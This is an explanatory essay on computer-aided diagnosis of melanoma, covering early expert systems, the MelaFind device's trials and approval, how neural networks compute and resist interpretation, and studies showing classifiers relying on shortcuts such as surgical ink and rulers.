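*Computer Diagnosis of Skin Disease* (Potter and Ronan, 1990) describes CLINDERM, a much larger program that worked like a branching tree and used no weights. It ran on ordinary office computers and covered 548 skin diseases. In the paper's example, a 34-year-old labourer has lost colour from patches of his skin. The doctor picks phrases from a series of menus: the problem is on the skin, flat, a discolouration, paler than normal, widespread, and flaking on the upper body. Those choices lead to tinea versicolor, a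 fungal infection. The program then prints a consultation report with the chosen phrases, the diagnosis and alternatives such as vitiligo.

A family doctor could check that report line by line against the patient, but like MYCIN's printouts, it did not explain why the findings pointed to the disease.

To test CLINDERM, Potter and Ronan sent its descriptions of 129 cases to a dermatologist who did not see the patients. The dermatologist reached the same or nearly the same diagnosis as the program in 71% of cases, and in another 24% their lists of possible diagnoses overlapped. This shows that the program's descriptions usually fit its diagnoses, but not that the diagnoses were right, because the study did not compare them with laboratory tests or later developments. One description of ichthyosis, a dry-skin disorder, led the dermatologist to diagnose psoriasis because it mentioned "silvery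 scaling".

CLINDERM would not have helped the woman with the changing mole because Potter and Ronan left out single tumours. They explain that the appearance of these tumours is too ambiguous and that a definite diagnosis needs a biopsy. They add that a list of everything one lump might be would be excessively long.

### Programs that did the measuring

Other developers wanted the computer to examine the lesion itself. *An expert system for the early detection of melanoma* (1988) describes the Nevoscope, an instrument that shone light through a lesion and viewed it from several angles. Software used these views to measure the lesion's thickness and three-dimensional size without removing it. An expert system was meant to pick out lesions that might be malignant by combining these measurements, and others of colour, edge and surface, with the patient's skin type, way of life and family history.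 In 1988 the developers were still collecting the system's medical knowledge from dermatologists and published cases. The design was promising for explanation because doctors already use thickness to judge how dangerous a melanoma is.

A system in Milan, based on research that began at the National Cancer Institute in 1985, used a colour television camera. *Computerized system for clinical diagnosis of melanoma* (Ferrario and Barbieri, 1991) describes how the software found the lesion's outline and measured its shape, colour and texture. It combined these measurements with stored knowledge to calculate a malignancy index, and gave a first-level diagnosis. The developers compared its diagnoses of more than 200 lesions with those of expert clinicians, who found the results very encouraging. Agreement with clinicians is a limited test, because a program that repeats their mistakes will also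 agree with them.

Automatic measurement avoids disagreement between observers, because the same image always gives the same numbers. But those numbers may not measure what a dermatologist means by a term such as "asymmetry". Programs typically measured asymmetry by folding the lesion's outline along an axis and dividing the area that failed to overlap by the total area. A dermatologist who uses the ABCD rule also compares the colours and structures on each side, so she may call a round mole with a dark blotch at one edge asymmetrical when the program does not. Developers mostly chose features of size, shape, colour and texture that were easy to calculate. They rarely tried to measure pigment networks, dots and streaks, which were too complex.

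### When a network did the weighing

Diagnosis from features has two stages: a person or machine observes the features, and then a procedure weighs them. In the early 1990s, a team in Vienna had people observe the features and a small neural network weigh them. Binder, Steiner and Schwarz (1994) used dermoscopy images of 200 lesions: 60 common nevi, 60 dysplastic (atypical) nevi and 80 melanomas. Observers recorded each lesion's features on a standard questionnaire. The team trained the network on the answers and the pathologists' diagnoses for 100 lesions, and tested it on the other 100.

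The network classified 86 of the 100 test lesions correctly, and the human investigators 88. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, both had a sensitivity of 95%, and specificity was 88% for the network and 90% for the investigators. These differences amount to a few lesions, so on this small test the network was about as good as the experts, provided that people with a trained eye filled in the questionnaire.

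With this network, a doctor could check the questionnaire answers, such as whether the observer was right to record irregular streaks, but she could not follow how the network used them. She could follow the ABCD sum, in which each colour always adds half a point. In a typical network of this kind, intermediate units combine the answers, so the effect of streaks can depend on every other answer.

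By 2000 software was making the observations too. In *Computer-aided epiluminescence microscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, Binder, Kittler and colleagues describe a personal computer attached to a digital dermoscope. The program outlined the lesion correctly in 96% of cases and measured 107 features of its form, which a neural network used to rate how suspicious the lesion was. Given a random melanoma and a random benign lesion, the network would rate the melanoma as more suspicious about 94% of the time. With seven clinical facts added about each case, the figure was 97%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the added facts clearly helped with the harder task of telling common nevi, dysplastic nevi and melanomas apart.

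A doctor could check the outline to see whether the program had found the mole. Beyond that, she had only 107 measurements and a set of trained weights to examine. An engineer could look up the definition of each measurement, which isn't possible for the features that later networks learn directly from images, but few of the measurements would have helped the doctor decide whether to remove the mole.

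### MelaFind

MelaFind, which used this kind of program, was the first computer aid for judging suspected melanomas that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for the market. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) describes how it worked. A dermatologist wetted the mole with alcohol and held a camera against it for two or three seconds, while the device took ten images in different wavelengths from blue to near infrared. Software rejected poor images, outlined the lesion, calculated its features and classified it by how disorganised its structure was in three dimensions. The screen then displayed "MelaFind POSITIVE" or "MelaFind NEGATIVE".

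The software scored each lesion on a 10-point scale, according to a presentation at the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), a meeting of outside advisers. The original display did not show this score. A dermatologist could not tell whether a mole flagged as positive had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, or which of its features had contributed to the result.

In the main trial, MelaFind flagged 172 of 175 melanomas and other high-grade lesions, a sensitivity of 98.3%. It cleared only 157 of 1,457 harmless lesions, a specificity of 10.8%. Dermatologists had already chosen all these lesions for removal, so neither figure applies to moles in general. The FDA estimated that the dermatologists' specificity on these lesions was even lower, at 5.6%.

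The trial also shows how little a positive result meant. These counts include a few lesions that the main analysis left out:

| MelaFind result | Lesions | Melanoma or high-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,479 | 173 (11.7%) |
| Negative | 160 | 3 (1.9%) |
| No reading | 155 | 29 (18.7%) |
| All lesions | 1,794 | 205 (11.4%) |

Before using the device, a dermatologist could have put the chance of a dangerous lesion at 11.4%. A positive result raised it to 11.7%. A negative result was informative, but fewer than one lesion in ten received one. Lesions the device could not read were more likely to be dangerous than those with a positive result, and the FDA had the label changed to tell doctors to consider a biopsy for them.

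The developers had aimed for a sensitivity of at least 95%, and as a result MelaFind flagged almost every lesion. When 110 dermatologists judged 130 of the trial's lesions from photographs and case histories, they chose to biopsy 72% of the melanomas on average, against 97% for MelaFind. Four of them reached 95% or more, but they also chose to biopsy most of the lesions that were not melanomas. Their average specificity was 10%, about the same as MelaFind's.

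The FDA's advisers voted eight to seven, with one abstention, that MelaFind's benefits outweighed its risks. Dermatology Times' *FDA panel gives lukewarm nod to MelaFind device* reports that FDA staff had reviewed the device negatively. The agency approved it in November 2011 but required a further study. Only trained dermatologists could use it, and only as one part of their assessment.

An FDA medical officer told the 2022 panel that in that study, dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a lesion, saw the MelaFind result and decided again. They switched to a biopsy for 31% of the lesions with a positive result. Only 7% of those extra biopsies found a melanoma or high-grade lesion, and the doctors' sensitivity rose by about 2%. The study had aimed for an increase of more than 10%, according to MedPath's registry entry, *Post-Approval Study of MelaFind*, which lists the study as terminated.

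A German experiment that the officer described had a similar outcome. It randomly assigned 211 dermatologists to judge 130 lesions with or without the MelaFind result. Sensitivity was 69.5% without it and 78% with it, but specificity was 55.9% without it and 45.8% with it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 62.7% without the device and 61.9% with it. The doctors who saw the results chose more biopsies but were no better at telling melanomas from harmless lesions. However, the officer also cited a review of seven studies that found gains in both sensitivity and specificity.

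The manufacturer later displayed the hidden score on the screen. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Approves PMA Supplement for MelaFind from STRATA Sciences* describes a company study of 160 dermatologists in which average sensitivity rose from 76% to 92% and specificity from 52% to 79% once the doctors saw the result and the score. This was a much better outcome than the yes-or-no result alone had produced. A plausible reason is that a low score could reassure a doctor about a mole that was only just positive. However, the company ran the study at a conference and compared the same doctors before and after they saw this information. The score also showed only how suspicious the software rated a mole, not the reason for the rating.

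MelaFind failed commercially despite the improved display. By 2022, the FDA believed that nobody was selling it, though the agency had not revoked its approval. NS Medical Devices reports that the manufacturer, STRATA Skin Sciences, licensed the device's images to another company as part of a financial turnaround and kept the approval and patents while it concentrated on rebuilding its XTRAC business. The device's documented weaknesses are the false alarms, the lesions it could not read and the small benefit in the follow-up study. Opacity may have made the false alarms harder to tolerate, since dermatologists had no grounds for dismissing them, but none of these records lists it as a cause of the failure.

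In March 2026 the FDA moved this type of device into a less strictly regulated class, although most of its advisers had wanted more evidence. It relied partly on data from MelaFind, which had by then been discontinued. The order, published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), requires makers to show that doctors diagnose more accurately with the device than without it, but does not specify how to measure accuracy. In the German experiment, MelaFind's yes-or-no display would have met this requirement if accuracy meant sensitivity alone, but not if it meant balanced accuracy.

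## Why does a neural network give no reasons?

Engineers chose what the older programs measured, but modern skin-cancer networks take in the photograph itself, and training determines what they measure. Nobody writes these measurements down or, usually, knows what most of them are. Many of these networks are convolutional, which means they analyse a picture patch by patch.

### From pixels to percentages

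Suppose the dermatologist photographs the mole on the woman's calf through a dermoscope, and software shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

The first layer passes filters over them. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the program multiplies every pixel value by the weight in the same place and adds up the results. To keep the arithmetic short, take a single colour, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a patch at the left edge of the mole, where pale skin gives way to dark pigment:

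| Row of the patch | Row of the filter | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.8, 0, −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.9, 0, −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.8, 0, −0.3 | 0.5 |

The total is 1.8. On even skin, the positive and negative products cancel, and the total is 0. At the right edge of the mole, the total is about −1.8, and many networks replace negative totals with 0. So this filter picks out places where the picture darkens from left to right, which is easy to describe.

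Sliding the filter across the whole picture produces a grid of totals called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces a stack of 64 maps. A 3-by-3 filter in the next layer typically covers all 64 maps at once, so it has 576 weights and adds 576 products into one number. After several such layers, a single number can depend on most of the mole through thousands of earlier sums, so it is very hard to describe what that number measures.

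Networks differ in filter sizes and number of layers, but their last stages are often similar. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, trained a network on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopy images with seven diagnoses. In its last stage, the network averages each of 768 feature maps into one number. To score each diagnosis, it multiplies the 768 averages by 768 weights and adds the results. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the ABCD rule, but with 768 unnamed items instead of four named ones.

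Finally, the program converts the scores to percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there are only three diagnoses, with scores of 2 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and 0 for anything else, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the percentages are 67% for melanoma, 24% for nevus and 9% for anything else.

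### How the weights get their values

The weights start as random numbers, or as values left over from training on everyday photographs. Suppose this mole is one of the training images, and the pathologist found a harmless nevus. The network gave that answer a probability of only 24%. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which here is 1.4. At 90% it would have been 0.1. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over thousands of images. ResNet-50, a common design, has about 25 million weights, and they all change together.

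The error depends only on the label and the percentage, so training does not favour features that a dermatologist could name, such as a blue-whitish veil or an irregular streak. If responding to a ruler reduces the error as much as responding to a veil, nothing in the training procedure steers the network towards the veil, and networks do learn shortcuts of this kind. Even a medically sound feature may have no name. Some mixture of fine textures, for example, might predict melanoma well even though dermatologists have never needed a word for it.

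*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with aeroplanes, whose designers give each part a function. Co-author Wojciech Samek uses the example of the Airbus A340-600, according to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. It has more than four million parts, and engineers must document what each one does. The neural network ResNet-50 has about six times as many weights, and training produces no record of what each one does.

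### Why publishing the weights would not help

Publishing a network's weights would end only the secrecy, which *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) calls an "extrinsic" lack of transparency. The network would still be intrinsically opaque, for several reasons.

A weight is meaningful only if we know what it multiplies. In the ABCD rule, each point of asymmetry adds 1.3 to the score. But a weight of 0.013 deep inside a network multiplies a number that is itself a sum of hundreds of products, so a doctor can't say what the 0.013 applies to.

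It makes more sense to examine whole units, meaning a filter together with the map it produces. Some units respond to something recognisable, but many may respond to the same thing. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found more than a hundred units related to dogs. Switching one off may change nothing, because the others still carry the information.

A unit can also respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes this as common, and *Glyph* (2026) reports that single dimensions of large medical models typically mix unrelated clinical concepts. In another ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found a mop-like feature that helped identify both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. They suggest that such mixing is worse in narrow networks, which have too few units to give each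 feature its own. In a skin-cancer network, one unit could respond both to a blue-whitish veil and to a blue sticking plaster. A dermatologist who saw the unit was active would not know which of the two had activated it.

### Equally accurate networks can differ inside

Even if researchers worked out what every unit in one network does, their findings might not apply to another network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 networks whose training differed only in its random starting point. Each classified close to 75.9% of a set of everyday photographs correctly, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the photographs. The paper also describes ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in their random starting point. The accuracy of these classifiers varied more from one to another on some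 skin types than it did overall. For most skin types this could have been chance, but for one fairly dark type it probably was not.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found the same with medical images. They trained 1,000 networks, 50 for each combination of five tasks and four designs, and changed only the random starting values of the last layer within each group. In statistical tests, all but two of the networks were indistinguishable from the best in their group. Even so, the diagnosis could depend on which network a hospital happened to pick for 1.2% of the blood-cell images with one design and 50% of the breast ultrasounds with another. The ultrasound figure needs some caution, because accuracy in one of the ultrasound groups varied by up to 16%, and there may simply have been too few test images to detect real differences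 between those networks.

Networks that agree on a diagnosis may still have reached it from different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call this decision-basis multiplicity. They trained pools of 100 networks on standard benchmark data, including pictures of clothes and everyday objects, and used four explanation methods to estimate which parts of the input mattered. These estimates could differ between networks of similar accuracy, even when the networks gave the same answer. The evidence is indirect because it depends on the explanation methods, and Apicella and colleagues make no claim about what the networks computed internally.

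The random start may even affect how readable a network is. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports attempts to decode what each patch of a picture contributed in vision transformers, another design for image networks. In one case, three training runs on the same data produced one network that could be decoded as expected, one in which the pattern was reversed, and one with no usable pattern.

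Melanoma networks seem to have more in common than these results suggest. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built an image generator with seven controls, one for each sign on a dermatologists' checklist. They turned up one control at a time and recorded how much each network's melanoma score changed. They ranked the seven signs by this change and compared the rankings between networks, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.88 between networks of the same design with different random starts, and 0.72 between different classifiers.

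Another method gave only 0.32 and 0.07 for the same comparisons. But it had done worse on test networks that the team had trained to detect one known sign, so the higher figures are more believable. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 networks trained on one image collection and in all six trained on another. The effect of regression, the faded areas in a lesion, did not hold for the second collection. The controls for adjusting these features were also imprecise, because the one for pigmentation changed the veil more than it changed pigmentation, according to a separate program that scored the images. The networks therefore all respond to pigmentation or to something that changes with it.

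### Asking the network "why?"

A dermatologist who asks "why?" may want any of four things, and a network compares with an expert system differently on each.

| What she wants | Expert system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The steps | A list of rules and facts | Every multiplication, about four billion for one image in a ResNet-50 |
| The deciding feature | She can change one finding and run the program again | There are no findings to change, only pixels |
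| A justification | Usually missing, but a specialist can defend or reject the rule | There is no stated rule to defend or reject |
| Evidence that it is usually right | Tests on known cases | Tests on known cases |

The network's trace is complete but unreadable. Someone checking one multiplication a second would need more than a century to get through a single diagnosis.

The dermatologist needs another method, such as a heat map, to estimate which pixels mattered to the diagnosis and what they showed.

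The lack of a justification is more serious in neural networks than in expert systems, because a specialist could at least examine an expert system's rules. Swartout caught the digitalis program's mistake about thyroid disease this way. A network may contain an equally bad assumption, spread over thousands of weights, without anyone knowing there is something to check.

### What researchers have found inside medical networks

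Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal parts do. Dreyer and colleagues developed SemanticLens, a tool that names a network's units. For each unit, the tool collects the image patches that activate the unit most, then uses a second network, trained on pictures and text, to find the written description that best fits those patches.

Researchers examined a melanoma classifier and found units that matched a blue-white veil, irregular streaks and a regular border. Unit 403 matched a ruler, unit 508 a blue sticking plaster and unit 272 red skin. The plaster and red-skin units counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while the ruler unit counted slightly more towards melanoma.

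The team then removed 40 units that it had linked to such irrelevant cues, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean images improved a little, but the network remained highly sensitive to the cues. Adding a red tint to pictures of non-melanoma lesions still reduced accuracy on them by more than 20%, presumably because other units also carried information about redness. The problem shrank substantially only when the team retrained the network on images to which it had added artificial rulers, plasters and redness. The labels therefore helped the team find a fault, but did not fully explain how the network used the colour red.

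Sparse autoencoders are small extra networks meant to deal with mixed units. Each one rewrites the main network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which may be active for any one image. It must then rebuild the original numbers from those few, which tends to make each feature specialise. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a chest X-ray model and found that the new features were more likely to have a single meaning than the original units.

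In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. One model, BiomedParse, represents each image with 1,536 numbers, which the autoencoder converted into up to 8,192 features. A language model then described what the images scoring highest on a feature had in common. In a separate run, the same language model was given those images and five descriptions, and it picked the right description for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 features from the other model. Random guessing would have been right for about 20 of 100.

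With just ten features, the score for recognising anatomy fell from BiomedParse's 0.91 to about 0.80. That is 87.8% of the original performance, but the percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing scores 0.5. The features described the type of scan, the viewing angle, the body part and the patient's age or sex. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study could not find features for disease, and no medical expert checked the descriptions.

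The names given to features can also make them seem better understood than they are. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), which used a sparse autoencoder on tissue slides, acknowledges that the training method does not guarantee features that a person can interpret. *MedConcept* (2026) gives every feature the best-fitting term in a medical dictionary, even when no term fits well. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the advice that researchers should change a feature and observe what happens, as well as look at the images that activate it most.

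Akash and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their skin network. They used a language model to propose 25 visual descriptions for each diagnosis, then searched the network's internal numbers for matching patterns. Adding the patterns back was enough to restore the diagnosis, but deleting them usually changed it little. On a measure of the damage done by deletion, the skin network scored 0.42, compared with 0.95 for a network that diagnosed eye disease. Most of the patterns lay on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it, and those for melanoma had names such as "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches". Few covered the inside of the lesion, where dermatologists look for pigment networks and varied colours. Akash and colleagues think the network's main evidence was there.

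A dermatologist could use such a tool to learn that a unit labelled "blue-white veil" was active for the mole on the woman's calf, but she would not know whether the label was right in this case or whether the diagnosis would have been different without that unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that describing features one by one leaves out how they interact, and that explaining behaviour means tracing those interactions from layer to layer. Even a complete map of the interactions would be a readable trace, and the dermatologist would still need medical knowledge to judge whether the network weighted the features correctly.

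### Why a percentage is not a reason

The network also outputs 67% for melanoma. This percentage shows how high melanoma scored relative to the other diagnoses on the list, but not what in the picture led to that score, so it is not a reason for the diagnosis. If the developers divide all three scores in the earlier example by two, the 67% becomes 51%, even though every feature map stays the same. The percentages always add up to 100, so even a photograph of a coffee cup would get percentages for skin diagnoses unless the developers had added a way to reject it.

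Developers do rescale scores like this, to make a network well calibrated. When a well-calibrated network gives lesions a 67% chance of being melanoma, about 67% of them turn out to be melanoma. Raw percentages are often poorly calibrated. Akash and colleagues, for example, made errors on rare diagnoses count for more during training. This helps a network recognise rare diseases, but it also tends to push the percentages for those diseases above their true frequency.

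Calibration makes the network's output usable because a calibrated 70% means a 70% chance, unlike a MYCIN certainty factor of 0.7. A dermatologist who would remove any mole with more than a 5% chance of melanoma can compare the network's figure with her threshold.

But calibration describes groups of lesions, so a well-calibrated program may be unable to tell one lesion from another. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a program that gives every lesion a 5% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 50. Calibration also doesn't ensure that networks agree. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) warns that two models that are equally good at ranking patients by risk can give the same patient materially different risks. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, in a well-calibrated group of networks,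 two networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong.

Calibration may also fail when conditions change. The *Underspecification* paper compared two networks for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting values. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four types of camera used in training, but markedly different on a fifth. A clinic that buys a new dermoscope would therefore have to recheck the percentages on lesions whose diagnosis it already knows.

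## How accurate are the networks, and on what cues?

Doctors cannot find the reasons for a network's diagnosis in its weights, so they have to base their trust in it mainly on test results. In the best-known early test, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford (2017) took Inception v3, a Google network already trained on 1.28 million everyday photographs, and trained it further on about 127,000 pictures of skin disease. Earlier programs had typically been trained on fewer than a thousand pictures.

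The team compared the network with at least 21 dermatologists on three sets of biopsied lesions. For each picture, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Most of them did worse than the network, which usually had a higher sensitivity at the same specificity. Its area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.91 on all three sets. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so a perfect network has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

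In these tests, the dermatologists judged pictures and could not examine the patients or ask how a mole had changed. Of the 111 dermoscopy images, 71 showed melanomas, a far higher share than a clinic would see. The network's lead was also small on the broader task of sorting lesions into nine groups of diseases, where it was right 55.4% of the time and two dermatologists were right 53.3% and 55.0% of the time. Esteva and colleagues called for tests in real clinics. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that nobody outside the team could check even the original result, because the team had not released its images.

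### Newer tests on harder cases

In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE, a program that combines the outputs of 90 networks, on new patients at eight German university hospitals. ADAE won a 2020 competition run with the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public archive supplies many of the training images in this field. Between April 2021 and March 2023, doctors in the dermatology departments photographed 1,910 suspected melanomas and recorded their own diagnoses. Surgeons then removed the lesions, and pathologists examined them. The team used one hospital's lesions to set ADAE's alarm threshold and the other 1,571 to test it.

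| | Doctors | ADAE |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised, out of 653 | 479 (73.4%) | 602 (92.2%) |
| Other lesions recognised as not melanoma, out of 918 | 760 (82.8%) | 618 (67.3%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.1% | 79.8% |

ADAE recognised 123 more melanomas than the doctors did, but the doctors had been suspicious enough of all 653 melanomas to have them cut out, even when they recorded a different diagnosis. If they had removed only the lesions that ADAE flagged, they would have avoided 618 excisions but left 51 melanomas in place. They would also have left 30 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer that also needs treatment, because ADAE detects only melanoma.

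ADAE's advantage over the doctors was greatest where they were least sure. The doctors had a balanced accuracy of 90% to ADAE's 82% on lesions they diagnosed with high confidence, but 59% to ADAE's 76% on lesions where they rated their confidence at two out of five. ADAE was weaker on small lesions, with an AUC of 0.80 for those of 6 millimetres or less and 0.92 for larger ones. Its overall AUC was 0.92 when it averaged six photographs of each lesion and 0.90 without averaging, compared with 0.95 on the competition's own test images.

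A newer kind of network does better than the early ones but still falls short of the most experienced doctors. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. The study compared 652 physicians with an older network and with PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks). Its 1,117 cases covered nine diagnoses and included rare and difficult lesions and pictures of uneven quality.

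| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopy images, ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopy images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than ten years of experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm did worse with the extra photographs and patient details than without them, although a dermatologist would normally want both. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the image-only version had a balanced accuracy of 82%, against the physicians' 65%, and a specificity of 94%. If both figures come from the same threshold, its sensitivity was about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions, more than the expert dermatologists did.

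General-purpose language models that accept pictures are worse at diagnosing skin lesions than a small specialised network. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports an October 2026 test on 200 biopsied lesions. Lynch, a dermatologist, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopy image of each lesion and asked them to choose one of six diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra named 84 correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 named 85. Lynch also trained Inception v3, the design the Stanford team had used, on 68,011 skin images for about twenty minutes, and it named 125 correctly.

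None of the three was reliable on melanoma. The small network correctly identified 13 of the 30 melanomas, Claude Fable 5.1 identified 11 and GPT-6 Astra eight. The errors also differed in how dangerous they were, which these counts don't show. GPT-6 Astra called 14 melanomas basal cell carcinomas, and a doctor who believed it would still have treated the patients. The small network called 14 melanomas harmless moles or warty growths (seborrhoeic keratoses), and a doctor who relied on this might have sent the patients home.

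The small network had one advantage over the language models, which got no examples. It learned from the ISIC archive, and the test lesions came from a collection released through ISIC. Lynch removed every other picture of the same lesions and patients from the training set, but the remaining pictures may still share cameras and clinic habits with the test pictures. Such similarity could affect almost any skin-cancer network's score, because a network can learn from anything in the picture.

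### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often draw on the skin with a blue or purple surgical marker to show which lesion to biopsy. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a Heidelberg team tested whether the ink affected a network's diagnosis. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopy images and was already approved for sale in Europe as a medical device.

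The team took pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked pictures to cut out the ink and show mainly the lesion. The network scored all three versions:

| Version of the picture | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Nevi cleared, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
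| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

With ink on the skin, the network flagged 41 more harmless moles. Both versions showed the same moles, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of inked and clean pictures from different patients. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of nevi and melanomas alike, so melanomas still mostly scored higher. But many nevi now crossed the alarm threshold, and the small drop in AUC doesn't reflect most of that problem.

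Cropped pictures gave better results than even the clean ones. Something else around the moles may have been raising their scores, or the network may have done better with a closer view. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The team suggests that melanomas had ink markings more often than nevi did in the network's training images. If so, the network had partly learned which moles earlier doctors had found suspicious. This helps it score well on old pictures but does not help a dermatologist who wants a second opinion, because the ink around her patient's mole reflects only her own suspicion.

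Newer systems can have the same fault. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, studied OpenFlamingo, a freely available model that takes both pictures and text. When they added blue and purple marks to computer-generated pictures of skin, the model rated the pictures as more likely to show malignancy. When the prompt included example cases, the marks still had this effect on dark skin but not on light skin. The prompt can change which shortcuts a model uses, and for which patients.

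### Rulers, hair and dark corners

*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes the most common things other than skin in a large ISIC collection of skin pictures. A dermoscope's round lens often leaves dark corners, hairs cross the lesion and break up its border, and rulers add straight lines. A hair can hide part of the lesion, which makes any diagnosis harder. If photographers use rulers more often for lesions that worry them, a network can use the ruler as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

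Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, looked for such shortcuts by inspecting 3,466 dermoscopy images by hand. They recorded seven types of artefact: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel used with the lens, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None correlated more than modestly with malignancy. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), however, cites earlier work that found a strong correlation for black frames and ruler marks. The results may differ because the researchers used different image collections.

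But other evidence suggested to Bissoto and colleagues that something outside the lesion mattered a good deal. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group had trained networks on pictures with a black box over the lesion that hid at least 70% of the image. The AUC was 0.86 with the full pictures and still 0.71 with the lesion hidden. It fell to 0.60 when the team replaced the remaining background with an average of all the training images, so the surrounding skin and objects had contained much of the useful information.

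Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations. A network might add up many cues, each too weak to stand out in a table of correlations. They think it more likely that the important cues are ones nobody had labelled, such as differences between cameras that are too slight for people to see.

A network that can see the lesion may make less use of the background than this experiment suggests. Some of the background information may also be medically sound. With the lesion hidden, the networks did just as well on pictures from a second collection, so they were not relying only on quirks of the first. The lesion's size is one cue that could carry over between collections, and Bissoto and colleagues found that it became much more important to networks that could not see the lesion. Dermatologists also consider size, but photographers do not keep the scale constant, so a small mole photographed from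 close up can look like a large one.

Size may have influenced ADAE as well. In the German study, the network correctly cleared 83% of the non-melanomas up to 3 millimetres across but only 44% of those over 15 millimetres. The doctors' specificity also fell, from 93% to 60%. Both evidently treated size, or something that goes with it, as a sign of melanoma.

### How a high score can hide a shortcut

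Suppose a clinic has pictures of 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, and its doctors had inked 90 of the melanomas and ten of the nevi. Developers randomly choose half the pictures for training and keep the rest for testing. A program that responded only to ink would have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 90% on the test pictures, without using any feature of the lesions.

Adding 10,000 more pictures from the same clinic would make the 90% figure more precise but would not reveal the fault. The program would clear every lesion, including every melanoma, at a clinic that photographs moles before marking them, and would flag every lesion at a clinic that marks them all first. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% at both clinics.

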